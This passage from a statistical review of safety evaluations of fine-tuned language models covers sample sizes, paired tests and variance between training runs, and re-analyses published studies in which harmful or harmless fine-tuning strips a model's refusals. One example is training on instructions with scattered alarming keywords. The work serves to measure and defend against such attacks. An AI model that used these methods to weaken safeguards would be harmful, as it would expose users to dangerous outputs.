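Kaplan uses the same rule and gives the conversions for stricter designs: multiply by 1.16 for 90% power and by 1.29 for 95%.

Suppose the starting model's true rate is *p*₀, the fine-tuned model's is *p*₁, and the rise is *δ* = *p*₁ − *p*₀. If the two runs are independent, their variances add up, and

*δ* = 2.80 × √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/*n*).

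The rise appears on both sides of the equation because *p*₁ depends on it, so finding it requires solving a quadratic. The table gives the solutions in percentage points.

| Prompts | Starting ASR 1% | Starting ASR 5% | Starting ASR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| 330 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 520 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

With 100 prompts, the size of JailbreakBench, a model can go from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering nearly 10%, and one study in five will still find no significant change. A researcher who already knows what rise to look for can turn the formula round to get the number of prompts:

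*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/*δ*².

The normal approximation is rough when counts are low, but an exact calculation for a starting model that refuses everything gives similar answers. In that case, the fine-tuned model must give at least six harmful responses for a significant result on McNemar's exact test. For an 80% chance of six or more, its true rate of harmful responses must be at least 7.8% with 100 prompts or 2.4% with 330.

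An underpowered study also exaggerates the rises it does find. With 330 prompts, a starting rate of 5% and a true rise of 3 points, the standard error is 1.9 points, so only measured rises above about 3.8 points are significant. About 35% of studies will find one, and all of them will overstate the true rise. If journals and readers mostly notice significant results, the published rises will be too large on average.

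### What pairing saves

For a paired test, let *D* be the share of discordant prompts. The change in a prompt's label is +1, −1 or 0, with mean *δ* and variance *D* − *δ*². Putting this variance into the rule above and solving for *δ* gives

*δ* = √(7.85*D*/(*n* + 7.85)).

| Prompts | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 330 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
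| 520 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

A dash means the design can't reach 80% power, because the rise needed is larger than the share of prompts that changed. In the best case, every discordant prompt goes from refusal to answer, so *D* equals *δ* and the formula reduces to 7.85/(*n* + 7.85). This is a rise of about eight prompts, whatever the size of the test.

Pairing helps most when the starting rate is high. At a starting ASR of 30%, two models with unrelated answers would disagree on about 46% of prompts. If they disagree on only 20%, the smallest detectable rise with 330 prompts drops from 10.4 to 6.8 points. At a starting rate of 1%, the smallest detectable rise can drop only from 3.6 to 2.3 points, because a model that refuses nearly everything provides little information about which prompts are hard.

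Wang found that on many tests of correct answers, the paired variance is close to *p*(1 − *p*), half of what two independent runs would give. By that rule, the smallest detectable rise with 330 prompts is about 7 points at an ASR of 30%. Nobody has checked the rule on refusals, and a fine-tuned model may resemble its starting model more closely than two unrelated models resemble each other. Wang also found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a p-value below 0.05 in an unpaired test and by 8 points in a paired one. In a paired test, averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to 2 to 4 points. These HumanEval figures are thresholds for significance, so 80% power requires a true difference about 1.4 times as large.

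A researcher has to guess *D* before the study or estimate it from an earlier checkpoint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which compares a model's acceptance rates on pairs of inputs, assumes that *D* is 20% and reports the smallest effect that McNemar's test would detect at several sample sizes. Reporting this is good practice, but 20% may have been too high. At that rate, the smallest effect detectable with its largest samples, of 2,500 pairs, would be 2.5 points, yet its smallest significant effects were 1.5 to 2.2 points.

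Miller gives a general planning formula that also covers repeated responses to the same question. In his worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. However, an arithmetic error makes the paired variance 1/9 instead of 1/12, and correcting it reduces the number of questions to 727. In his other example, which has 198 questions and very noisy answers, sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, after the same correction.

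### Why very low rates need thousands of prompts

Kaur's July 2026 power study applied this kind of calculation to eight evaluation suites, using 8,000 simulated tests per case to estimate how often each suite would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), and 59.3% for the largest suite (2,100 items). Reaching 80% power would require about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test or 4,670 in a two-sided test.

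The same calculation applies in the other direction, when fine-tuning doubles a rate from 0.5% to 1%. The power figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on AdvBench would detect the change only about 15% of the time. Kaur treats the two models' results as independent. If both models got the same prompts, and every prompt that drew a harmful response before fine-tuning still drew one afterward, a two-sided paired test would need about 1,600 prompts, still three times the size of AdvBench.

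The harm rates are assumed, and two of the suites don't measure harmful compliance. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Power also rises quickly with the harm rate. At 8%, half of the suites could detect a halving of that rate with 80% power.

Kaur distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper limit on one model's rate, which takes far fewer prompts. A model with a true rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of refusing all 520 AdvBench prompts, so refusing all of them is strong evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate is then 0.57%. Distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate is harder because the expected counts are only about five and three harmful responses, and chance can easily reverse counts that small. AdvBench can therefore support the claim that a fine-tuned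 model's rate is below 1%, but it can't reliably show whether fine-tuning doubled the rate from 0.5%.

Bounding has limits too. At a true rate of 0.1%, AdvBench would produce a clean result 59.4% of the time, so a clean result would hardly distinguish that model from a perfectly safe one.

Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, often report rates of misbehavior below 1%. Kaplan estimates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. But replies to the same question aren't independent, and some of these rates come from only eight questions.

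Kaplan suggests choosing questions on which the starting model's score isn't close to 0% or 100%. The score then has room to rise or fall, but this choice doesn't by itself reduce noise. Kaplan's self-interest test can detect a shift of about 3 points when the model gives acceptable answers 95% of the time, but the shift must be 6.5 to 11 points when that share is between 63% and 85%. Borderline questions are useful only if fine-tuning changes the model's answers to them more than its answers to easy ones.

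### Adding the variation between training runs

The calculations so far concern one checkpoint. For a claim about a training recipe, the error in the measured rise has four parts. With *R* training runs, *n* prompts and *K* responses per prompt from each checkpoint,

variance of the rise = V(run)/*R* + V(prompt)/*n* + V(run × prompt)/(*Rn*) + V(response)/(*RnK*).

- V(run) is the variance of the true average rise from one training seed to another.
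- V(prompt) measures how much the average change differs between prompts. It uses each prompt's change, not its rate, so a request that both models always answer counts as zero change.
- V(run × prompt) covers changes specific to a seed and a prompt, as when one seed weakens refusals about fraud and another weakens refusals about weapons.
- V(response) is the randomness of single responses, added up over the two models.

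The formula assumes the researcher samples new responses from the starting model for each training run. Reusing one set of *K* responses from the starting model saves money, but the starting model's share of V(response) is then divided by only *nK*.

Adding prompts shrinks every term except the first. Studies such as Fraser and colleagues' suggest that the standard deviation between runs is 1 to 4 points for small models. The table below adds between-run standard deviations of 2 and 4 points to the unpaired calculation, for a study with one training run.

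| Prompts | SD 2: start 1% | SD 2: start 5% | SD 2: start 30% | SD 4: start 1% | SD 4: start 5% | SD 4: start 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 22.1 |
| 330 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| 520 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 2,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

If the standard deviation between training runs is 4 points, increasing the prompts from 330 to 2,000 hardly helps at low starting rates. A study that trains once then can't reliably attribute a rise of less than 11 points to the recipe, even with unlimited prompts. The 4-point columns are probably too pessimistic for a model whose final rate is near zero, because such low rates have little room to vary between runs. They are more realistic for a model that ends up answering at least a third of the requests.

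Only more training runs lower this floor, and how much they lower it depends on where the standard deviation (SD) comes from. If the researcher can take the SD from earlier work, the floor is 2.80 × SD/√*R*. If the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs, the floor is higher because the calculation uses the t distribution. The floors below are in points and assume unlimited prompts.

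| Runs | SD 2, known | SD 2, estimated | SD 4, known | SD 4, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | – | 11.2 | – |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The smallest detectable rise appears larger with three runs and an estimated standard deviation than with one run and a known one, because the single-run calculation takes its standard deviation from other studies. That calculation is only as reliable as the match between those studies and this recipe. When the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation, going from three runs to five nearly halves the smallest detectable rise, so five is a sensible minimum for a paper about a recipe's effect.

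### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a training run uses as much of the budget as 1,000 *response pairs*, where a pair is one judged response from each model, and the total budget is equivalent to 6,000 pairs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, so V(run) is 0.0004, and that V(prompt) is 0.03, V(run × prompt) is 0.01 and V(response) is 0.06. These values are invented, but they fit two models that disagree on about a tenth of the prompts. Each row below uses the equivalent of 6,000 pairs or slightly less, except the one marked with an asterisk, which uses 5,320.

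| Runs | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 330 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 330 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4* | 330 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 500 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 4.9 |

Spending the whole budget on one checkpoint is the worst choice in the table, even with 5,000 prompts. Four runs with 500 prompts each do best. A fifth run leaves money for only 200 prompts per run, and the increase in prompt error outweighs the gain from the extra run. The table treats the standard deviation between runs as known. If the researcher has to estimate it, the case for more runs is stronger.

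When the set of prompts is fixed, a simple rule says how much testing each run deserves. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

response pairs per run ≈ √(V(response)/V(run) × cost of a run in pairs).

In the example this is √(150 × 1,000), or about 390 pairs, so one response to each of 330 prompts is close to the best choice. If a run cost as much as 100,000 pairs, as it might for a large model, this would rise to about 3,900 pairs, or 12 responses per prompt.

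Writing new prompts changes the calculation again. An appendix to *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves, for its own estimator, that with a fixed number of responses and free prompts, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance. The same argument applies to an average rate. But a good harmful prompt isn't free, since somebody has to write it, check it and make sure it doesn't duplicate another. For a single checkpoint, the best number of responses per prompt is then about

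*K* ≈ √(V(response)/V(prompt) × cost of a prompt/cost of a response pair).

If a prompt costs as much as ten pairs and the variances are those in the example, *K* is between 4 and 5.

Other fields face the same choice between asking more questions and repeating each one more often. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which tests systems that search for documents and then answer questions from them, uses an earlier audit of 96 questions to forecast the precision of new designs. With a target of 34.35 million tokens, it considers 446 questions with two searches each and one reading of the results, 298 questions with three searches and one reading, or 174 questions with two searches and five readings. Reading the same evidence five times instead of once cuts the number of questions by more than half.

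*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) splits a budget of model outputs between new tasks and repeated attempts at the same task, then uses disagreement between attempts to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, this gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% at 1,100 outputs each. The gain is largest when repeated attempts agree, which is typical of firm refusals. But repeating a task doesn't measure how a model would do on tasks outside the benchmark, so the method looks better suited to estimating harmfulness on a fixed list of forbidden requests than on harmful requests in general.

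### Counting sources as well as prompts

Prompts from the same category or template give overlapping information, so a plan needs to include the number of sources the prompts come from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark with many variants of each question template. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

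The loss of precision can be predicted before the evaluation. Qiu estimated the correlation within templates from a pilot of 15 original questions, then forecast that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. On questions outside the pilot, the actual factor was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and individual forecasts were off by up to 16%. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss for other systems to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from only three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well.

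The textbook design effect was less accurate because it assumes an unlimited number of sources. A researcher who draws 8 of 10 available repositories has sampled most of them, so the variance from the choice of repositories is multiplied by 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. Leaving out this correction produced errors of 13% to 35%. The correction applies when the goal is to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. For claims about harmful requests beyond the benchmark, the number of possible sources is close to unlimited, so the textbook formula is appropriate.

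Qiu's planning procedure also works for harmful prompts, with one change. The researcher labels each prompt's source, uses per-prompt results from earlier models to estimate the correlation within sources, and calculates the standard deviation of each feasible design. A before-and-after study needs the correlation between changes in the results for prompts from the same source, so the earlier results should come from a similar fine-tuning. If that correlation is 0.1 and the starting rate is 5%, the smallest detectable rise is about 13 percentage points when 100 prompts are spread over all 44 SORRY-Bench categories, and about 18 when ten prompts are taken from each of ten categories.

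Qiu's pilot took 2,560 responses, more than the 1,600 needed for one full evaluation, so a pilot of that size is worth running only if the researcher reuses it, for example across many checkpoints. The correlation also differs between models. Widened intervals worked well for single attempts, but when success meant at least one correct answer in 16, they contained the true score only 76% to 85% of the time on concentrated designs. Intervals for an at-least-once attack success rate probably have the same problem.

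### Error from the judge and its instructions

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds the judge and the wording of its instructions to the things a different laboratory might have chosen, alongside prompts and training runs. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the standard errors that researchers usually report were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected ones were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large.

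The safety application used 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons also paid Messing's salary for the work. Three judges labelled every response under several wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how it affected each judge added 12.4%.

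Error from the choice of judge, like the variance between training runs, doesn't shrink as the test grows. Messing shows the effect with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With 100 comparisons, intervals from one judge with one set of instructions contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around that one judge's result.

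Messing's factor applies to a single score, so multiplying every smallest detectable rise by two or three would be a mistake. In a before-and-after comparison, a judge's overall strictness largely cancels, but a tendency to treat the fine-tuned model's style differently does not. Messing's model leaves out this interaction between judge and tested model. If it exists, it adds variance that only more judges or human labels can reduce.

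Messing also compared the cost and precision of 360 designs for the safety test. At the usual budget, using fewer prompts and more judges reduced the standard error by 9%. Using three judges and three wordings on all 141 responses reduced it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, reduced it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the usual design. For most fine-tuning studies, adding a second and third judge is a cheap check because they can label responses the researcher already has.

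### Testing in stages

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear can save money, but it requires a stricter significance threshold. Testing at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A simple fix is to choose the five points in advance and lower the threshold to 0.01 at each.

Kher and colleagues use a Bayesian method to choose which prompt to test next. Every prompt starts with a Beta prior for the probability that the model refuses it, and each new response updates that prompt's distribution. The method estimates how many prompts the model refuses more often than some threshold, such as 95% of the time. It calculates how much one more response to each prompt would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about this number, then tests the prompt with the largest expected reduction.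 With a 95% threshold, a prompt that the model answers half the time soon stops getting requests, because its refusal rate is clearly below 95%. A prompt that the model has refused 40 times in a row may still get more, since its true refusal rate could be slightly below the threshold.

On two tests of AI agents, this method reached the same accuracy as testing all prompts equally often, with 43% to 44% fewer responses. On JailbreakBench, it saved no responses at the 95% threshold, because the model refused most prompts almost every time, and it takes many responses to show that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

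Another version compares two systems. It chooses each prompt by the sum of the expected reductions for both systems, then sends that prompt to both so that neither gets an easier set of prompts. In a simulation with a budget of half a response per prompt for each system, it picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal testing. A before-and-after study could also use this version.

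Kher and colleagues fix the total budget in their experiments, so a researcher who wants to stop early has to add a stopping rule, such as a 97.5% posterior probability that the fine-tuned model is worse. The posterior remains valid when the data determine what to test next, if the statistical model and the prior are right, but such a rule doesn't limit false alarms to 5% of studies. The researcher can estimate how often false alarms would occur by simulating the study beforehand. The method also treats the benchmark as a fixed list of prompts. It reduces response variance, which was a small part of the error in the worked budget above once the researcher had tested several runs.

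### Detectable rises and rises that matter

With enough prompts, almost any fine-tuning will produce a statistically significant change, because no two sets of weights behave identically. A rise from 30% to 34% is detectable with 2,000 prompts, but it may matter little for a model that already answers almost a third of harmful requests, since users can reword a refused request and try again.

Small rises at low rates can matter much more and are harder to detect. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of dangerous answers to requests about weapons from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is 100 more dangerous answers per 100,000 requests, but an unpaired test would need about 23,500 prompts per model to detect the rise. Kaur assumes that the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 prompts. On that assumption, benchmarks can still provide useful evidence at these rates. Kaur concludes that developers should look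 for other kinds of evidence, instead of building larger benchmarks, only for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur also derives the amount of evidence needed from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks an elevated harm rate and half that rate are equally likely. Release then requires test results that are 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the elevated one. This takes 915 prompts without a harmful response if the elevated rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

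The practical way to plan a fine-tuning study is to choose the smallest rise that would change a decision, then design a test that can detect it. Suppose a bank decides that a rise of 3 points would stop it from deploying a chatbot, and the variances are the same as in the worked budget. To test one checkpoint, the bank needs about 870 prompts with one response to each. A researcher who wants to show that the recipe itself causes a rise of 3 points needs about eight training runs with 600 prompts each. If that costs too much, the researcher can state in advance what larger rise the study can detect, and report a null result as a limit on the rise rather than as evidence that fine-tuning left the model as safe as before.

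## Which published fine-tuning results survive error bars

Rises of ten percentage points or more in the attack success rate (ASR) mostly survive error bars, even when the researchers trained each model only once and reported no interval. Differences of one to five points between datasets, defences or training settings mostly don't, because the studies used too few prompts and training runs to detect them.

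### How nine studies report uncertainty

*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, from legal questions to openly harmful instructions, to find out what kind of data weakens a model's safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) rewrote harmless instructions so that the starting model tended to refuse them, then trained it to answer them, which also made it answer harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tried to remove the safeguards of 21 open models in nine ways, eight of which used fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu et al., 2026) combined two existing defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested the combination on ten prompts.

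The table compares these four studies with five discussed earlier.

| Study | Prompts | Training runs reported per configuration | Uncertainty given with the main safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330 | 1 | None |
| Fraser and colleagues | 440 | 5 | Range over seeds |
| Pandey and colleagues | 80, under each of 3 attacks | 1 | None |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 240 | 3 | Standard deviation over seeds |
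| *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* | 1,840 | 4, with different settings | Band over settings |
| Kaplan | 35 harmful requests and 60 other questions | 1, with a second seed for some results | 95% intervals |
| Akram and colleagues | 10 | 1, but 2 for one configuration | A Wilson interval and two Fisher tests |
| Wang and colleagues | 520 (AdvBench), plus two other sets | 1 | None |
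| Hossain and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Highest score from 40 trials | None |

These nine studies are a convenience sample that leans towards work with repeated training runs or calculated intervals, so they probably make the field look more careful than it is. Even so, four of the nine give no measure of uncertainty with their main results, and only Kaplan and Akram and colleagues give an interval or a test. This fits Beyer and colleagues' remark that few papers report any uncertainty, but nine hand-picked studies can't confirm it.

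The studies also used different decoding methods. Qi and colleagues used greedy decoding, as did Wang and colleagues, at least in their control experiments. Akram and colleagues sampled one response per prompt at temperature 0.7 without fixing a seed.

### Large rises

The rates Qi and colleagues published in 2023 all correspond to whole numbers out of 330, so anyone can recover the counts and calculate the missing intervals. The table shows the number of harmful responses, along with the rate and its 95% Wilson interval in per cent.

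| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 10 harmful examples | 6: 1.8 (0.8 to 3.9) | 293: 88.8 (84.9 to 91.8) |
| Llama-2, 10 harmful examples | 1: 0.3 (0.1 to 1.7) | 165: 50.0 (44.6 to 55.4) |
| GPT-3.5, Alpaca | 18: 5.5 (3.5 to 8.5) | 105: 31.8 (27.0 to 37.0) |
| GPT-3.5, Dolly | 15: 4.5 (2.8 to 7.4) | 79: 23.9 (19.7 to 28.8) |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 1: 0.3 (0.1 to 1.7) | 53: 16.1 (12.5 to 20.4) |
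| Llama-2, Dolly | 2: 0.6 (0.2 to 2.2) | 40: 12.1 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0: 0.0 (0.0 to 1.2) | 62: 18.8 (14.9 to 23.4) |

None of the before-and-after intervals overlap. The smallest rise is for Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly, from 2 harmful responses to 40. The published tables don't show which prompts changed, but even if both of the original harmful responses turned into refusals, McNemar's exact p-value would be below one in a billion.

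Clustering weakens the Dolly result more than sampling error does. Qi and colleagues found that safety eroded more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories in all five of their benign cases, so changes within a category tend to be correlated. With 30 prompts per category and a correlation of 0.1, the Dolly rise is still 3.3 standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 2.1, slightly below the 2.23 needed for significance with 11 clusters. The rise is clear for these 11 topics, but if they are treated as a sample from a wider range of harms, this rise, the smallest of the five benign results, is borderline.

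Each rate comes from a single training run. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points, the top of the range seen in small models, the Dolly rise would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Qi and colleagues also report 13 configurations of Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, varying the learning rate, batch size, training method and number of passes through the data. The ASR ranges from 13.0% to 46.4%. Although these runs don't repeat one recipe, they are nearly as useful as repeated runs, because an unlucky seed can't explain 13 results that are all far above 0.3%.

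To produce the rise for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, the GPT-4 judge would have had to mislabel more than a quarter of the fine-tuned model's harmless responses. That much error is unlikely given how well the judge agreed with four members of the team, who scored 400 responses themselves. When they split the scores into harmful and harmless at 3 out of 5, chance-corrected agreement between people and the judge was 0.79. Agreement on exact scores was lower, at 0.54, which matters because the published rate counts only scores of 5.

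The size of an increase in harmfulness is much less certain than its direction. Qi and colleagues repeated some tests on AdvBench's 520 prompts, using a list of refusal phrases as the judge. The same Llama-2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave 27 harmful responses, or 5.2%, with an interval of 3.6% to 7.4%. On their own benchmark, the interval was 12.5% to 20.4%. The two intervals can fail to overlap because neither accounts for a change of prompts or judge.

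Some later results are just as secure. Pandey and colleagues don't state the number of prompts with their results, but their rates suggest there were 80. The overall rates all match whole numbers out of 80, and the category rates fit groups of 12, 21, 16, 17 and 14, which add up to 80. If so, fine-tuning on one of the harmful datasets raised the number of successful GCG attacks from 11 to 28 (unpaired p = 0.002), and fine-tuning on the other raised it to 45.

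Wang and colleagues found an even larger contrast. They put four alarming keywords into harmless instructions, either in a block at the end or scattered through the text, and trained the model to give its normal, helpful answer. Before training, the model refused 94% of the instructions with a block and 91% of those with scattered keywords. After training, the ASR on AdvBench was 5% with the block and 69% with scattered keywords. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place, whereas training on scattered ones makes it less inclined to refuse in general.

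Each of those figures comes from one training seed, and runs in this setting probably vary a lot. When the same team diluted its main dataset with 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 maths problems, the ASR was 86%, 81%, 95% and 56%, respectively. It is hard to see why adding 1,500 problems would have no effect and adding 2,000 such a strong one unless training noise is large. But even if the standard deviation between runs were 15 points, a 64-point gap would be three standard errors. Wang and colleagues write that they rely on the large contrasts and not on differences of a few points, which is the right way to treat results from single runs.

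Their absolute rates need more caution. On AdvBench, a Llama model trained on their main dataset had an ASR of 94%, which counts every response without a refusal phrase. The same model's mean harm score was 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at most 46% of its responses can have scored 5, the threshold that Qi and colleagues used. The 94% is therefore not comparable to the 88.8% for GPT-3.5.

Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result instead of a typical one. For every pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the highest StrongREJECT score (on a scale from 0 to 1) among trials that preserved the model's general ability. The highest score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Picking the highest of 40 noisy scores exaggerates harmfulness. If all the trials were equally harmful and their errors independent, the expected exaggeration would be 2.2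 standard errors, or about 0.05 with 313 prompts. Subtracting that would still leave every model at about 0.7 or higher, so the finding that determined attackers can break all these models survives the correction.

### Differences of one to five points

Pandey and colleagues report that Llama also became more vulnerable after training on harmless specialist data, particularly legal and cybersecurity questions. For the legal data, the attack success rate rose by 5.0 points under the GCG attack, 2.5 under AutoPrompt and 1.2 under PEZ. These increases amount to four, two and one more successes out of 80.

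The rise under GCG, from 11 to 15 successes on 80 prompts, has an unpaired p-value of 0.39, and a paired test would not make it significant either. Successes rose by three for copyright and two for manipulation and fell by one for cybercrime, so at least six prompts changed outcome, at least one of them towards refusal. The smallest McNemar p-value compatible with those figures is 0.22. With 80 prompts and a starting rate of 14%, an unpaired test reliably detects only rises of about 18 points or more. A paired test needs a rise of about 9 points even if no prompt changes towards refusal.

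Here are some other small differences, with p-values from the unpaired two-proportion test.

| Comparison | Harmful responses | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before and after legal data, three attacks combined (Pandey and colleagues) | 45 and 52 of 240 | 2.9 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on Alpaca plus 500 or 1,000 safety examples (Qi and colleagues) | 65 and 73 of 330 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
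| Llama-2 trained with a batch size of 64 or 128, at the higher learning rate (Qi and colleagues) | 104 and 113 of 330 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 trained with two keywords or one at the start of each instruction (Wang and colleagues) | about 47 and 68 of 520 | 4 | about 0.04 |

The p-value for the three attacks combined is too low, because it treats 80 requests under three attacks as 240 independent ones. Even so, it is far from significant. For the safety examples, a paired test could make the difference between 500 and 1,000 examples significant, but only if the two models disagreed on no more than 12 of the 330 prompts. Two separately trained models that each answer about a fifth of the requests would almost certainly disagree on more than that. Adding safety examples clearly helped (the count without them was 105), but these figures don't show whether 1,000 examples work worse than 500.

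The keyword comparison is significant at the 5% level for the two checkpoints, but it isn't evidence about the recipes used to train them. If the standard deviation between training runs is only 2 points, the p-value rises to about 0.24. A larger difference in the 2023 results also loses significance. Qi and colleagues say that smaller batches generally lead to more erosion, and for Llama-2 at the standard learning rate, reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the count from 53 to 78. The unpaired p-value rises from 0.015 to about 0.07 after allowing for the same variation between runs. Their claim about the learning rate is much safer, since raising it took the count from 53 to 113.

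Statistical uncertainty affects comparisons between defences most, because a few points often decide which one a paper recommends. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 without a defence and 0.79 with TAR, which they call a minor signal. With 313 prompts, the standard error of that difference from the choice of prompts alone could be as much as 0.03, and TAR had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences were within 0.04 of no defence. A defence could lower the true score by about 0.1 and still produce such a result, but a model that scores 0.75 after an attack is hardly protected. The conclusion that these defences mostly fail therefore holds up, although a ranking of them would not.

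Small gaps between models' scores can also depend on which model grades the responses. For CRL, a defence whose developers released a trained model, the average score was 0.85 both with and without the defence when GPT-4o mini was the grader. When a fine-tuned Gemma model was the grader, the average was 0.70 with the defence and 0.76 without. Hossain and colleagues publish both sets of scores.

The limit on lost ability also adds noise. A trial counts only if accuracy on a subset of 560 MMLU-Pro questions falls by no more than a tenth of its starting value. For a model that starts at 45%, that allows a drop of 4.5 points, while the 95% confidence interval for a single accuracy measurement is plus or minus 4.1 points. Chance therefore partly determines which trials qualify, though using the same questions before and after fine-tuning should reduce the error.

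### Two runs of one configuration

In September 2026, Akram and colleagues published a rare direct measurement of how much a small test's results can change when the test is repeated. They trained Llama-2-7B with one of three defences: Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training; Booster, which makes its weights less sensitive to a simulated harmful update; or both. They then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, all three models refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the combined model two.

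The team trained the combination twice with identical settings, once for this comparison and once for a study of its settings. It refused two of the ten prompts (20%) in the first run and four (40%) in the second, and the paper reports both figures.

Akram and colleagues also calculate that Booster's 50% has a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.35 for five refusals against two, and 1.00 for five against four. They estimate that distinguishing 50% from 20% would take about 40 prompts per model, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred, which agrees with the planning formula. On ten prompts, McNemar's exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level unless the two models differ by at least 60 points.

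Ten prompts are barely enough to show that the attack worked. Booster's refusal rate halved, but the exact p-value for that fall is 0.063. The corresponding p-values are 0.016 for Vaccine and 0.008 for the combination.

The second run also undermines the choice of settings. In the test of four strengths for the Booster component, the default looked best, with 40% refusals against 30% for each of the others. That 40% comes from the second run, and the first run's 20% would have made the default look worst.

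The main measure of harmful content was the average score from OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer. The combination scored 0.315 and 0.329 in its two runs, and Booster scored 0.401. The combination's two scores are close, but two runs give almost no information about the true spread. If Booster's runs vary as much as the combination's, the 95% interval for the 0.079 gap between Booster and the combination's mean is ±0.15.

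The paper describes its findings as a pattern, not an established effect, and lists further weaknesses, including a keyword measure that can rate a polite refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. It discloses these limits well, but the test is very weak. Ten prompts can't support the paper's advice to companies on which defence to choose for which product.

### When a paper reports no change

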